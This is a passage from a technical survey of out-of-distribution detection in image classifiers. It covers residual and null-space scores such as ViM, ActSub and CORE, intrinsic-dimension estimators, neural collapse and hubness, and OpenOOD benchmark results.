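The null space depends instead on the classifier's final weight matrix $W$, which has one row per class. It contains every direction $q$ for which $Wq=0$. Adding $q$ to a feature vector $h$ changes no class score, because $W(h+q)=Wh$. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features has a null space of at least 1,048 dimensions. A ViT-B/16 has only 768 features, so its null space may contain only the zero vector. Its features can still have a residual, which depends on variance.

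A simple example is a network with three features and two classes. The score for "dog" is the first feature and the score for "bird" is the second, so the null space is the third axis. Training images of dogs scatter around (4, 1, 0) and those of birds around (1, 4, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in the first two features and 0.1 in the third. The principal subspace with $D=2$ is the plane of the first two features. An OOD input has the features (4, 1, 1).

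| Quantity | Average for dog images | OOD input |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for "dog" and "bird" | 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| Distance to the dog mean within the plane | 1.25 | 0 |
| Distance to the dog mean, all three features | 1.26 | 1 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance to the dog mean | 3 | 100 |
| Length of the residual | 0.08 | 1 |

The input has exactly the same class scores and distance within the plane as a perfect dog. Even its full Euclidean distance is below average, because the ordinary variation between dogs is larger than the input's deviation in the third feature. Only the residual and the Mahalanobis distance, which divides by the small variance of the third feature, show that the input is out of distribution.

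In this example, the direction that the classifier ignores is also the one with the least variance, but a classifier can ignore a high-variance direction too. If the third feature measured background brightness and varied widely in the training images, the classifier would still ignore it, but PCA would include it in the principal subspace.

### Testing the two parts separately

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, the reconstruction error is the length of the residual, while the likelihood score uses only the principal subspace. The table compares their AUROC on the final features, which shows whether the residual or the principal subspace carries more of the signal.

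| ID and OOD data | Mahalanobis, all features | Likelihood in the principal subspace | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 95.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 95.1% | 95.5% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 73.6% | 81.1% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN | 90.6% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 96.8% | 96.0% |
| SVHN, LSUN | 92.5% | 97.1% | 96.0% |

Reconstruction error beat Mahalanobis distance in all six tests, even though it uses only what the projection discards. But the likelihood beat reconstruction error in four of them, so both what the projection keeps and what it discards carry a signal. Reconstruction error was also less dependable in earlier layers. In one layer of the CIFAR-10 network, its AUROC on SVHN was 48.5%, about chance, while the likelihood reached 88.8%.

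Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, divided the Mahalanobis distance itself. Along the principal directions, the squared distance is a sum with one term per direction:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is the deviation from the mean along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training data along it. They computed parts of this sum for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as OOD data. All 512 terms gave an AUROC of 93.92%. The first nine terms, whose directions account for about 70% of the variance, gave 88.09%, and the other 503 gave 94.05%.

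The ranking was reversed for classification. A simple classifier using the first nine principal components had 94.1% accuracy, as good as one using all 512. With only the other 503 components, accuracy was 20.5%, where guessing would give 10%. Kamoi and Kobayashi also replaced the class Gaussians with a single Gaussian for all the data, and AUROC stayed at 93.92%.

Lee and colleagues derived the Mahalanobis score from the softmax classifier, but these results suggest that it works for a different reason. However, the experiment with separate components used only images of house numbers as OOD data, so it does not show that the same directions would distinguish an unfamiliar animal from familiar ones.

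### Null-space scores and ViM

Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called NuSA, which is the length of the feature vector after removing its null-space part, divided by its full length. They were concerned that someone could add strong noise from the null space to an image without changing the network's output. In the three-feature example, NuSA is 0.97 for the OOD input and almost 1 for a typical dog.

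Cook and colleagues trained small networks on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with an extra loss term to control this ratio, and used the other five as outliers. Averaged over all 252 such splits, NuSA did better than several dedicated outlier detectors but worse than k-NN. The test may have favoured k-NN, since the input features came from a larger network trained on all ten classes, so the outlier classes could already form their own clusters.

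Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combined the residual with the class scores. They first shift the origin of the feature space so that the constants $b_c$ drop out of the scores. They then turn the length of the residual into a score for an additional "unknown" class:

$$f_0(x)=\alpha\,\lVert r(x)\rVert,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\text{average largest class score}}{\text{average residual length}}$$

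Both averages are over training images. The ViM score is the softmax probability of this extra class, so higher values indicate a less familiar input. In the three-feature example, $\alpha$ is about 50. A dog with an average residual scores 4 for both "unknown" and "dog", so its ViM score is just under one half. The OOD input scores 50 for "unknown", and its ViM score is almost exactly 1.

If $p$ is the ViM probability, then

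$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha\,\lVert r(x)\rVert+E(x)$$

where $E(x)$ is the energy score. The left side rises with $p$, so ViM ranks inputs exactly as the sum of the scaled residual and the energy would.

Wang and colleagues tested it on BiT, a variant of ResNet trained on ImageNet. The last three columns give FPR95.

| OOD dataset | Average residual length | Energy | Residual alone | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
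| Textures | 8.16 | 73.9% | 11.2% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 5.16 | 96.4% | 65.5% | 61.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.04 | 73.4% | 67.9% | 44.0% |
| iNaturalist | 4.65 | 75.0% | 80.4% | 55.7% |

The residual score worked extremely well on textures but worse than the energy score on the plants and animals in iNaturalist, where residuals were shortest. Wang and colleagues suggest that iNaturalist requires fine distinctions between similar classes, which a score without class information cannot make. The ImageNet-O result probably makes the residual score look better than it is, because the images in that dataset were chosen to fool existing detectors.

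ViM's advantage also depended on the network. Its average FPR95 was about 12 points lower than Mahalanobis distance's on BiT (41.5% against 53.3%), but only about one point lower on a vision transformer (18.1% against 19.5%).

### Splitting features by their effect on the class scores

The null space contains only directions with no effect at all on the class scores. *Activation Subspaces for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) extends it with directions that have a small effect. Its method, ActSub, factorises the weight matrix by singular value decomposition:

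$$W=U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in feature space. Moving one unit along the $i$-th column shifts the vector of class scores by a distance of $\sigma_i$, the $i$-th singular value. ActSub sorts the directions from largest to smallest singular value, calls the first $k$ "decisive" and the rest "insignificant", and projects each feature vector onto each group. It sets $k$ so that the two parts have about the same average length over the training images, which requires no OOD data.

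ActSub scores the insignificant part of an image's features with a method similar to k-NN. It compares that part with the insignificant parts of a random 10% of the training images and averages the highest cosine similarities. The paper applied the same score to each part of the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using the benchmark's near-OOD and far-OOD sets.

| Part of the feature vector | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD FPR95 |
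|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 73.7% | 60.5% |
| Whole vector | 70.1% | 40.8% |
| Insignificant | 76.3% | 29.3% |

Removing the directions that matter most for classification lowered FPR95 by more than 11 points for far-OOD inputs but raised it by six points for near-OOD inputs. For near-OOD inputs, the whole vector worked better than either those directions alone or the vector without them.

Moving along one insignificant direction in feature space raises all class scores by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. In many networks, this direction is almost the same as the one with the smallest non-zero singular value.

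The ResNet-50's training features vary widely along this direction, so PCA places it mostly in the principal subspace. When ActSub's similarity score used the PCA residual instead of the insignificant part, far-OOD FPR95 was 63.0%. Forcing that one direction into the residual lowered it to 34.9%, and using the exact null space lowered it to 31.1%. The first change reduced FPR95 by 28 points while barely affecting the number of dimensions, so high dimension alone cannot explain the reduction.

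The paper attributes the signal to a lack of training. The loss does not depend on the insignificant directions, so the network should behave along them like one with random weights, whose features can still separate many kinds of input. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The gradient of the loss with respect to the feature vector is zero along the null space, but training keeps updating $W$ and the earlier layers that compute the features, so the features can still change. A comparison with an untrained network would help settle this.

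For near-OOD inputs, ActSub adds a second score computed from the decisive part. This score uses SCALE, an existing method that multiplies all of an image's activations by one common factor before computing the energy. Applying SCALE to the decisive part instead of the whole vector lowered near-OOD FPR95 from 59.8% to 56.4% but raised far-OOD FPR95 from 16.5% to 29.3%. ActSub then raises the insignificant score to a power and multiplies it by the decisive score. The combined score had an FPR95 of 52.6% on near-OOD inputs and 14.3% on far-OOD inputs, both lower than either score achieved alone.

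The insignificant part was much less useful in MobileNetV2, a smaller network. Its average FPR95 over four far-OOD sets was 68.9%, compared with 44.3% in ResNet-50. MobileNetV2's energy score did better, at 62.4%. This may be because MobileNetV2 has 1,280 features for 1,000 classes, which guarantees a null space of only 280 dimensions. On a vision transformer, the best version of ActSub performed about as well as relative Mahalanobis distance, at 64.1% against 65.4% on near-OOD and 29.2% against 28.8% on far-OOD.

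### A residual that keeps class information

ViM and NuSA measure how much of a vector lies outside a subspace, regardless of class. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, use the direction of a residual instead, and compare it with what is normal for the predicted class. They remove only the component along that class's weight vector $w_{\hat y}$:

$$h_\perp=h-\frac{h\cdot w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_{\hat y}\rVert^2}\,w_{\hat y}$$

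CORE averages this residual over the training images of each class to get a typical direction for that class. The score for a new image is the cosine of the angle between its residual and the typical direction of its predicted class. CORE then puts this score and the energy on a common scale and adds them. The table gives average AUROC over eight OOD datasets.

| Network and ID data | Energy | Residual direction | CORE |
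|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 75.3% | 82.1% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 76.3% | 80.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0% | 84.3% | 86.7% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.3% | 82.3% | 84.3% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0% | 88.2% | 90.7% |

The scores of the other 99 or 999 classes still depend on the residual, so Yang and colleagues overstate when they describe it as everything the classifier discards. CORE therefore keeps class information that a null-space score loses, which may be why it can help with near-OOD inputs. On Swin-B, its AUROC was 83.1% on SSB-hard and 90.9% on NINCO, compared with 79.1% and 84.4% for energy. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, however, it reached 77.4%, below the 79.2% of energy alone. Yang and colleagues explain that very similar classes can share the same residual directions.

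### Why SNN's ablation does not contradict this

In the ablation by Ghosal and colleagues, the "least relevant" features gave twice the FPR95 of SNN. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that insignificant directions work best for far-OOD inputs, because the ablation changed how the network was trained. It replaced the maximum in SNN's class score with a minimum, so the network had to learn to classify images from the smallest products and relied on them. The detector also still used the whole feature vector. ActSub instead takes an ordinary classifier and scores the part of its features that the classifier hardly uses.

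Training on relevant features, as SNN does, and scoring ignored directions, as ActSub does, can both work. Both papers tested DenseNet-101 on CIFAR-100 with SVHN, iSUN, Textures and Places365 as OOD data. FPR95 averages 36.0% for SNN and 41.3% for ActSub over these four datasets, but 40.9% and 40.4% without iSUN. The comparison is rough because the networks came from different training runs.

Combining ActSub with SNN training would take some care, because ActSub needs a linear last layer, but an SNN-trained layer adds up different products for different images. The directions that leave its class scores unchanged therefore vary from image to image. A PCA residual would avoid this problem because it depends only on the features.

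### When training erases the signal

A residual score can fail if the network responds to almost nothing but class. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) examines this in networks trained on a single domain, such as satellite images or microscope slides. All the training images share the same style, so representing style does little to reduce the loss.

The paper measures how many directions the features use by their effective rank,

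$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of variance along principal direction $i$. If the variance is spread equally over ten directions, the effective rank is ten. For ResNet-50 networks on six of eight single-domain datasets, it was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes, although each vector had 2,048 entries.

A theorem in the paper bounds the difference between the k-NN distances of ID and OOD inputs. The bound has two terms. One measures how much the two groups differ within the class subspace, and the other measures how far their features extend outside it. If both terms are small, the distances must be similar.

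This bound applies to absolute differences, and even a small residual can help distinguish OOD inputs from ID ones. If the third feature in the earlier example were 100 times smaller for every image, the OOD input would still have a squared Mahalanobis distance of 100 if the detector used the exact covariance matrix. According to the paper, however, practical detectors shrink the covariance matrix, which limits how much they can amplify such a signal. The paper's measurements suggest that the signal is faint but present. In 28 of 30 tests on the six datasets, OOD features extended farther outside the class subspace on average than ID features did.

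The proposed remedy uses DINOv2, a network trained on varied images without class labels, as a teacher. It removes the class-related directions from the teacher's features and trains the classifier to predict what remains, in addition to its usual task. The teacher is needed only during training. For OOD inputs from other domains, FPR95 fell on average by 12.9 points with k-NN, 11.6 with Mahalanobis distance and 10.8 with ViM. The effective rank rose in 39 of 40 tests. For satellite images, it rose from 8.1 to 15.9. Distances thus worked better when the features used more dimensions, contrary to the simplest form of the first view.

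### Which directions to keep

Ignored or low-variance directions should work best when an input differs from the training images in something they share, such as texture or medium. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) supports this with measurements of how inputs deviate from their nearest class. ID deviations were concentrated in a few high-variance directions, whereas far-OOD deviations were spread over nearly ten times as many directions, including low-variance ones.

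The same pattern appears within the residual. For medical images, *MaRS* (2026) found that fewer than a third of the residual's directions held over 90% of its ID variance. The ratio of OOD to ID deviation was 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones. This is a reason to apply Mahalanobis distance to the residual, as *MaRS* does, instead of using the residual's length.

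A detector needs directions related to class to detect a new class that resembles the known ones. The clearest evidence comes from the DINOv2 teacher. A detector using its features without any class training accepted only 1.09% of OOD inputs from other domains but 81.21% of those from held-out classes in the same domain. The near-OOD results for ActSub's insignificant part are less extreme but support the same conclusion.

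Some unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data along directions in which those data already vary widely. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) proposes that this is why feature-based detectors miss image artefacts of certain colours. Mahalanobis distance gives such directions little weight, and a PCA residual excludes them. Euclidean distance on the whole vector would still include them.

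Janiak and colleagues compared directions one at a time and found that the best choice also depends on the network. Along many directions, one version of the BEiTv2 transformer separated ID from OOD inputs more strongly than another version did, but its FPR95 was no lower.

A deployed system will meet several kinds of unfamiliar input, which favours scores that combine ignored directions with class information, but the right balance between the two is hard to set in advance. ViM sets it from ID data alone. ActSub adjusts it by raising the insignificant score to a power. Its researchers chose that power using OOD validation images, and the best value was 0.5 for MobileNetV2, 1 for the vision transformer and 2 for ResNet-50.

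## Do distances lose contrast in the features of trained networks?

The concentration theorems, which describe how distances lose contrast in high dimension, apply to a trained network's features only if those features behave roughly like high-dimensional noise. An engineer can check this directly by computing distances from held-out images to the training images and measuring how much they vary. Beyer and colleagues did this for colour histograms by counting how many images lay within three times the distance to the nearest one. The more common check is to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the features.

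### Estimating dimension from neighbour distances

In data that fill $d$ dimensions evenly, the number of points within a distance $r$ of a given point grows as $r^d$. Doubling $r$ multiplies that number by two on a line, four on a plane and about a thousand in ten dimensions. Most of the points in a high-dimensional neighbourhood therefore lie near its outer edge, at almost equal distances from its centre. Estimators of intrinsic dimension infer $d$ from the distances between a point and its neighbours, and the more alike those distances are, the higher the estimate.

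The two-neighbour estimator, TwoNN, which Elena Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs only the distances $r_{i,1}$ and $r_{i,2}$ from each point to its two nearest neighbours. If the density is constant out to the second neighbour, the ratio $\mu_i=r_{i,2}/r_{i,1}$ follows the distribution

$$P(\mu_i\le\mu)=1-\mu^{-d}$$

The logarithm of the ratio then has a mean of $1/d$, which gives an estimate from $n$ points:

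$$\hat d=\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\mu_i}$$

An older maximum-likelihood estimator, by Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel, uses $k$ neighbours and gives a separate value at each point. With $r_i(x)$ as the distance from $x$ to its $i$-th neighbour, the local intrinsic dimensionality at $x$ is approximately

$$\hat d(x)=\frac{k-1}{\sum_{i<k}\big(\log r_k(x)-\log r_i(x)\big)}$$

Here are both estimates for two points with three neighbours each.

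| Distances to the three nearest neighbours | Two-neighbour estimate | Maximum-likelihood estimate, $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 3.8, 3.9, 4 | 38.5 | 26.1 |

Three neighbours are far too few in practice. *Intrinsic Dimensional Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* (von Brünken, Houle and Zimek, 2015) cites tests in which the maximum-likelihood estimate became stable at about 100 neighbours.

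Both estimates depend only on the ratios between neighbour distances, so they measure contrast, but only among near neighbours. Features that form tight, well-separated clusters could have little contrast within a cluster and a lot between clusters.

### Few dimensions in the last layer of image classifiers

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the features in 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The estimates rose in the early layers, peaked at 100 to 120 in the VGG and ResNet networks, and then fell steadily. In the last hidden layer they ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet, although the feature vectors had 512 to 4,096 entries. Networks with lower estimates in this layer classified test images more accurately, with a correlation of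 0.94.

These results agree with *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (Gong, Boddeti and Jain, 2018), which estimated an intrinsic dimension of 19 for the 512 features of a ResNet. When a second network was trained to compress the features to 19 numbers, accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes fell from 83.4% to 77.0%. Either the compression was imperfect or the other dimensions held some useful information.

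Distances in Gaussian data that filled 12 to 25 dimensions would have a relative spread of 14% to 20%, compared with 1.6% in 2,048 dimensions. This helps explain how k-NN distance can work on 2,048-dimensional vectors. But the first view may still apply to trained features, because Beyer and colleagues thought that neighbours could become unstable with as few as 10 to 20 dimensions.

The best evidence that trained features differ from noise comes from Ansuini and colleagues, who compared features from the last hidden layer of a VGG-16 network with Gaussian data that had the same means and covariances. The estimated intrinsic dimension of the real features was about 18 and barely changed with the number of images. For the Gaussian data, it was about a hundred times as high and grew with the sample size. The covariance matrix therefore misses most of the structure that keeps the distances to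 different neighbours distinct.

PCA also does not reveal the features' low intrinsic dimension. It took about 200 principal directions to capture 90% of the variance in that layer, which suggests that the features lie on a curved surface. A detector that kept only the leading 18 directions could lose much of the variation in the training data, even if 18 numbers would be enough to describe that variation.

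Training produces the low estimates of intrinsic dimension. In VGG-16 with random weights, the estimate barely changed from layer to layer. When Ansuini and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, the estimate stayed high in the last hidden layer.

### Vision transformers and language models

Later work found a similar rise and fall in transformers. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) estimated intrinsic dimension in a standard vision transformer and two versions of DINOv3 on 5,000 ImageNet images, and in three language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B) on 10,000 passages of text. The estimates rose in the early layers of all the architectures. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak in the middle layers of six language models, and *Shaping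 Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports one between the middle and the deeper layers, followed by a gradual decline. In the second study, the pattern was already visible early in training.

Schulte and Rügamer also plotted the neighbour distances behind the estimates. In the early layers of the language models, the distances to the first and the 64th neighbour grew by similar amounts, so their ratio shrank towards one. Distances lose contrast in these layers, as the first view would predict. But the number of coordinates cannot be the reason, because every layer of these models has 4,096 coordinates. In a test on artificial data with a true dimension of 50, adding coordinates hardly changed the estimates.

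A better explanation is how the variance spreads over directions. Schulte and Rügamer computed the entropy of the variances along the principal directions, which is the basis of effective rank. This entropy rose and fell with the dimension estimates in language models, vision transformers and convolutional networks. Vector lengths also grew along with neighbour distances in the transformers. A k-NN detector scales vectors to the same length before it measures distances, so estimates from unscaled features may not apply to it.

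### What the estimators fail to measure

Both estimators underestimate the true dimension when it is high. Ansuini and colleagues considered TwoNN accurate up to about 20 dimensions and treated higher estimates as lower bounds. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points from balls of known dimension and found that the shortfall grew sharply as the dimension increased.

Part of the reason is that points have no close neighbours. With 5,000 points in a 50-dimensional ball of radius one, the nearest to the centre is typically about 0.84 away. Most points lie near the ball's surface, so their neighbourhoods extend outside it and contain fewer points than the formula assumes. With more data, neighbours are closer and the estimate rises. *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) observed this increase in pretrained vision transformers, although the same layer had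 the highest estimate when only an eighth of the data was used.

This bias alone cannot explain values of 12 to 25 in the last hidden layer, because the same estimator gave far higher values for Gaussian data with the same covariances.

Schulte and Rügamer object more fundamentally that the estimates cannot be tracking the true dimension, even with a constant bias, because they rise in early layers and the true dimension cannot. Most network layers are Lipschitz maps, which stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor $L$. All the data within $r/L$ of an input therefore end up within $r$ of its output, so the ball of radius $r$ around the output holds at least as large a share of the data as the ball of radius $r/L$ around the input. As $r$ shrinks to zero, the constant $L$ stops mattering, so the dimension at the output cannot exceed the dimension at the input. The objection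 also applies to estimates made one class at a time.

The true dimension of a language model's set of representations is zero. There are only countably many finite texts, so their representations are isolated points rather than a continuous surface.

The proof is sound, but it applies in the limit of ever closer neighbours, whereas a detector uses neighbours at finite distances. An estimate that rises because neighbour distances are becoming more alike still measures something relevant to a k-NN search. The objection therefore weakens the reading of "18" as the number of independent quantities a network has learned much more than it weakens the narrower conclusion that neighbour distances in the last layer of image classifiers have far more contrast than those of Gaussian data with the same covariances.

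### Neural collapse and the contrast between classes

Neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink towards one point late in training, is an extreme case of low dimension. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) lists three other properties of neural collapse: the class means spread out evenly, the last layer's weight vectors line up with the class means, and the network in effect assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

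*BootOOD* (2025) adds that neural collapse makes feature lengths similar across classes and the clusters nearly spherical. Both changes should help Mahalanobis distance, which does poorly when feature lengths or cluster shapes differ between classes.

A fully collapsed network has the opposite of distance concentration. In an example with 100 classes of equal size, the features are scaled so that each class mean is at distance one from the overall mean. The cosine between any two centered means is −1/99, so they are about 1.42 apart. For any training image, 1% of the other training images are at distance zero and 99% are at distance 1.42. The contrast between the nearest and farthest is infinite, even though all images from other classes are equally far away.

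The arrangement of the training images in feature space does not determine where the network maps an OOD input. An input whose scaled feature vector is at right angles to every class mean lies 1.41 from all of them and is easy to detect. If the network instead maps the input onto a class mean, its distance to that mean is zero and no threshold will detect it.

Harun and colleagues tested how collapse affects OOD detection. Their networks, trained on ImageNet-100, had an encoder, which a penalty kept from collapsing, followed by a projector, whose fixed weights encouraged collapse. The table gives a measure of scatter within classes (lower means more collapsed), then the average FPR95 on eight OOD datasets, with ID as the positive class.

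| Network | Projector | Encoder | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 0.39; 65.1% | 2.18; 87.6% | 0.77; 94.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.34; 69.7% | 1.76; 86.2% | 1.11; 97.4% |
| ViT-Tiny | 2.75; 83.2% | 5.77; 90.9% | 2.47; 90.2% |

Within each two-part network, the more collapsed features gave better detection, but this pattern did not hold across networks. The ordinary VGG17 was more collapsed than the encoder but accepted more OOD images, and the ordinary ViT-Tiny was the most collapsed in its row but not the best at detection. A projector with one layer instead of two had slightly less scatter (0.375 against 0.393), but its FPR95 was 22 points higher. Harun and colleagues also used the energy score throughout, so their results show how collapse affects class outputs, not distances.

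The projector discarded a lot of information about unfamiliar classes. When Harun and colleagues trained new classifiers on VGG17 features to identify the classes in the OOD datasets, the error was 66% with the projector's features and 42% with the encoder's. A detector can therefore recognise an input as unfamiliar even when the features retain little information about its class.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* attributes the failures of distance methods in networks trained on a single domain to a loss of feature directions that is closely related to neural collapse. When DINOv2 was fine-tuned on single-domain images, effective rank fell during training while FPR95 tended to rise. Supervised contrastive training, which draws each class together, made k-NN worse on images from other domains (FPR95 of 44.4% against 35.0%) but better on new classes from the same domain (64.7% against 70.3%). It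 made Mahalanobis distance worse on both. FPR95 is computed here with OOD as the positive class.

The two sets of results are compatible. Collapse tightens the ID clusters, which allows a stricter threshold, but it can also pull OOD inputs towards them. This pull should be stronger in single-domain networks than in networks trained on the varied scenes and objects of ImageNet-100.

### Local dimension as a sign of an outlier

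A lack of contrast can reveal an outlier. If a tight cluster of points lies on a flat plane with an outlier ten units away, the outlier is about equally far from every point in the cluster. When its three nearest neighbors are at distances of 9, 9.5 and 10, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the dimension around it is about 13, even though all the points lie in two dimensions. Von Brünken and colleagues found this pattern in simulated data, where points on lines and planes had estimates close to one and two, respectively, and most of the noise points scattered around them had much higher estimates.

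Their outlier score, IDOS, compares the estimate at a point $q$ with those at the points in a reference set $N(q)$ near it:

$$\text{IDOS}(q)=\hat d(q)\cdot\frac{1}{|N(q)|}\sum_{p\in N(q)}\frac{1}{\hat d(p)}$$

An ordinary point scores about 1. A point with an estimate of 13 among neighbours with estimates of 2 scores 6.5.

Udayangani, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *SupLID*, adapted local dimension to road scenes, where a network labels every pixel and a detector has to find the unfamiliar objects. Their method works on a finished network with 304 features:

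1. Divide the image into small patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, and average the features and the energy-based confidence within each.
2. From the training patches of each class, keep the 400 with the lowest local dimension as a reference set.
3. Multiply each reference vector by its own local dimension. This deliberately distorts the set, with the aim that familiar patches should now have a higher local dimension relative to it than unfamiliar ones.
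4. Multiply the local dimension of each test patch, measured against the distorted set, by its confidence. A low product marks the patch as OOD.

The next table gives the average FPR95 over five sets of road images.

| Score | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| k-NN distance alone | 54.5% |
| Local dimension alone, undistorted reference set | 54.2% |
| Local dimension alone, distorted reference set | 50.2% |
| Energy alone | 40.3% |
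| Energy with k-NN distance in place of local dimension | 38.9% |
| SupLID with a random reference set | 35.5% |
| SupLID | 33.3% |

Udayangani and colleagues argue that k-NN distance suffers from the curse of dimensionality and that local dimension avoids it. The first two rows give little support for this, because the two scores did equally badly on their own. Local dimension was more useful in combination, where it beat k-NN distance by 5.5 points, but the method's reference set was built around local dimension and may have favoured it. The gain was also uneven. On the Lost & Found images of small obstacles on the road, SupLID's FPR95 was 50.1%, compared with 41.8% for energy and 21.6% for k-NN.

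### Hubs and antihubs

In high dimensions, a few points, called hubs, also appear in the nearest-neighbour lists of a great many others, while many "antihubs" appear in almost none. Let $N_k(x)$ be the number of points in a dataset that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. Its average is always $k$. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) measured the skewness of $N_5$, which is zero for a symmetric distribution, using 10,000 points with independent Gaussian coordinates. It was 0.1 in three dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100, where some points were in the lists of several hundred others.

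Hubs arise near the centre of the data. A point slightly closer to the centre than most is also, on average, slightly closer to the other points. This hardly matters in three dimensions, where each point has its own close neighbours, but in 100 dimensions all distances are similar, so a small advantage is enough to put a point in many nearest-neighbour lists. Radovanović and colleagues proved for Gaussian data that the advantage grows with dimension.

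They then examined 50 real datasets, where the skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of attributes and 0.80 with the maximum-likelihood estimate of intrinsic dimension. They also shuffled the values of each attribute separately, which keeps each attribute's distribution but destroys the dependencies between attributes. This raised the skewness from 0.8 to 5.5 for one set of handwritten digits with 216 attributes and an estimated dimension of about 8. If this pattern extends to network features, a last layer with an estimated dimension of 12 to 25 should have far milder hubs than would be expected from its number of features.

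The datasets were tables of measurements, gene data and texts, so the extension is a guess. Scaling features to length one complicates it further. Radovanović and colleagues found no hubs when they used cosine distance on Gaussian data centred on the origin. The directions of such data are spread evenly, so no point is central. Features that are never negative, like those of a ResNet, all lie to one side of the origin, so they do have a central direction.

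Antihubs probably matter more to a detector than hubs do. They tend to have large k-NN distances, which is also how a k-NN detector identifies OOD inputs. Antihubs among the ID images raise the threshold, so the detector accepts more OOD inputs. Measuring $N_k$ for the ID images that a k-NN detector wrongly rejects would show whether this happens in practice.

### Measuring contrast and error together

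Most of these measurements describe the training data or the detector's errors, but not both. *Beyond the Class Subspace* comes close to a joint test because it reports effective rank and FPR95 for the same networks. Across five datasets, detection tended to improve most where the paper's training method raised effective rank most. But the method also taught the network new features, so the extra dimensions may not have caused the improvement.

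A direct test would train one architecture with final layers of, say, 128, 512 and 2,048 features, several times each, with and without contrastive training. It would scale each network's features to length one and measure the relative spread of k-NN distances among held-out ID images. It would also measure the relative gap, meaning how much farther away OOD images are on average, separately for near-OOD and far-OOD sets. Estimates of local dimension at several sample sizes and the skewness of $N_k$ would show whether any loss of contrast comes from intrinsic dimension. Shuffling each feature separately across images would provide a noise-like version of the same data for comparison.

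Both the gap and the spread are needed because a smaller spread helps detection if the gap stays the same. The first view can therefore be right only if the gap shrinks faster than the spread as the intrinsic dimension rises, even when the added dimensions carry information about OOD inputs. If the gap shrinks faster only when the added dimensions carry no such information, irrelevant dimensions are the cause.

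## Do the reported gains hold for similar classes, larger datasets and newer models?

Most detectors outperform the alternatives in the paper that introduces them, where their inventors chose the networks and test sets. Zhang and colleagues charted the datasets used in more than 100 papers from major conferences and found no consistent pattern. Comparisons that run every detector on the same networks are a better guide to which gains hold up.

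### How OpenOOD compares detectors

Zhang and colleagues first released version 1.5 of OpenOOD in June 2023. For CIFAR and for ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, they trained three ResNet-18 networks with standard training and tested every post-hoc detector on the same three. For ImageNet-1K, they tested all post-hoc detectors on the same pretrained ResNet-50. The software tries several settings for each detector and keeps the setting with the highest AUROC on validation images.

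The benchmark reports near-OOD and far-OOD results separately, so good results on images of house numbers cannot offset poor results on similar classes. Each near-OOD group also includes a set from the same source as the ID data. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from Tiny Images, so a detector has little besides the objects themselves to distinguish them.

The benchmark's main table does not include SNN, even though two of SNN's three inventors helped write version 1.5. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* also omits SNN from its 2026 comparison, which used OpenOOD's online leaderboard, but nearly all the methods it compared were post-hoc.

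### Rankings by dataset

The table gives AUROC for seven post-hoc scores. ASH removes small activations and rescales the rest before computing the energy.

| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.0% | 90.7% | 83.3% | 90.1% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 82.5% | 90.9% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
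| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 82.4% | 93.9% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| k-NN | 90.6% | 93.0% | 81.6% | 93.2% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
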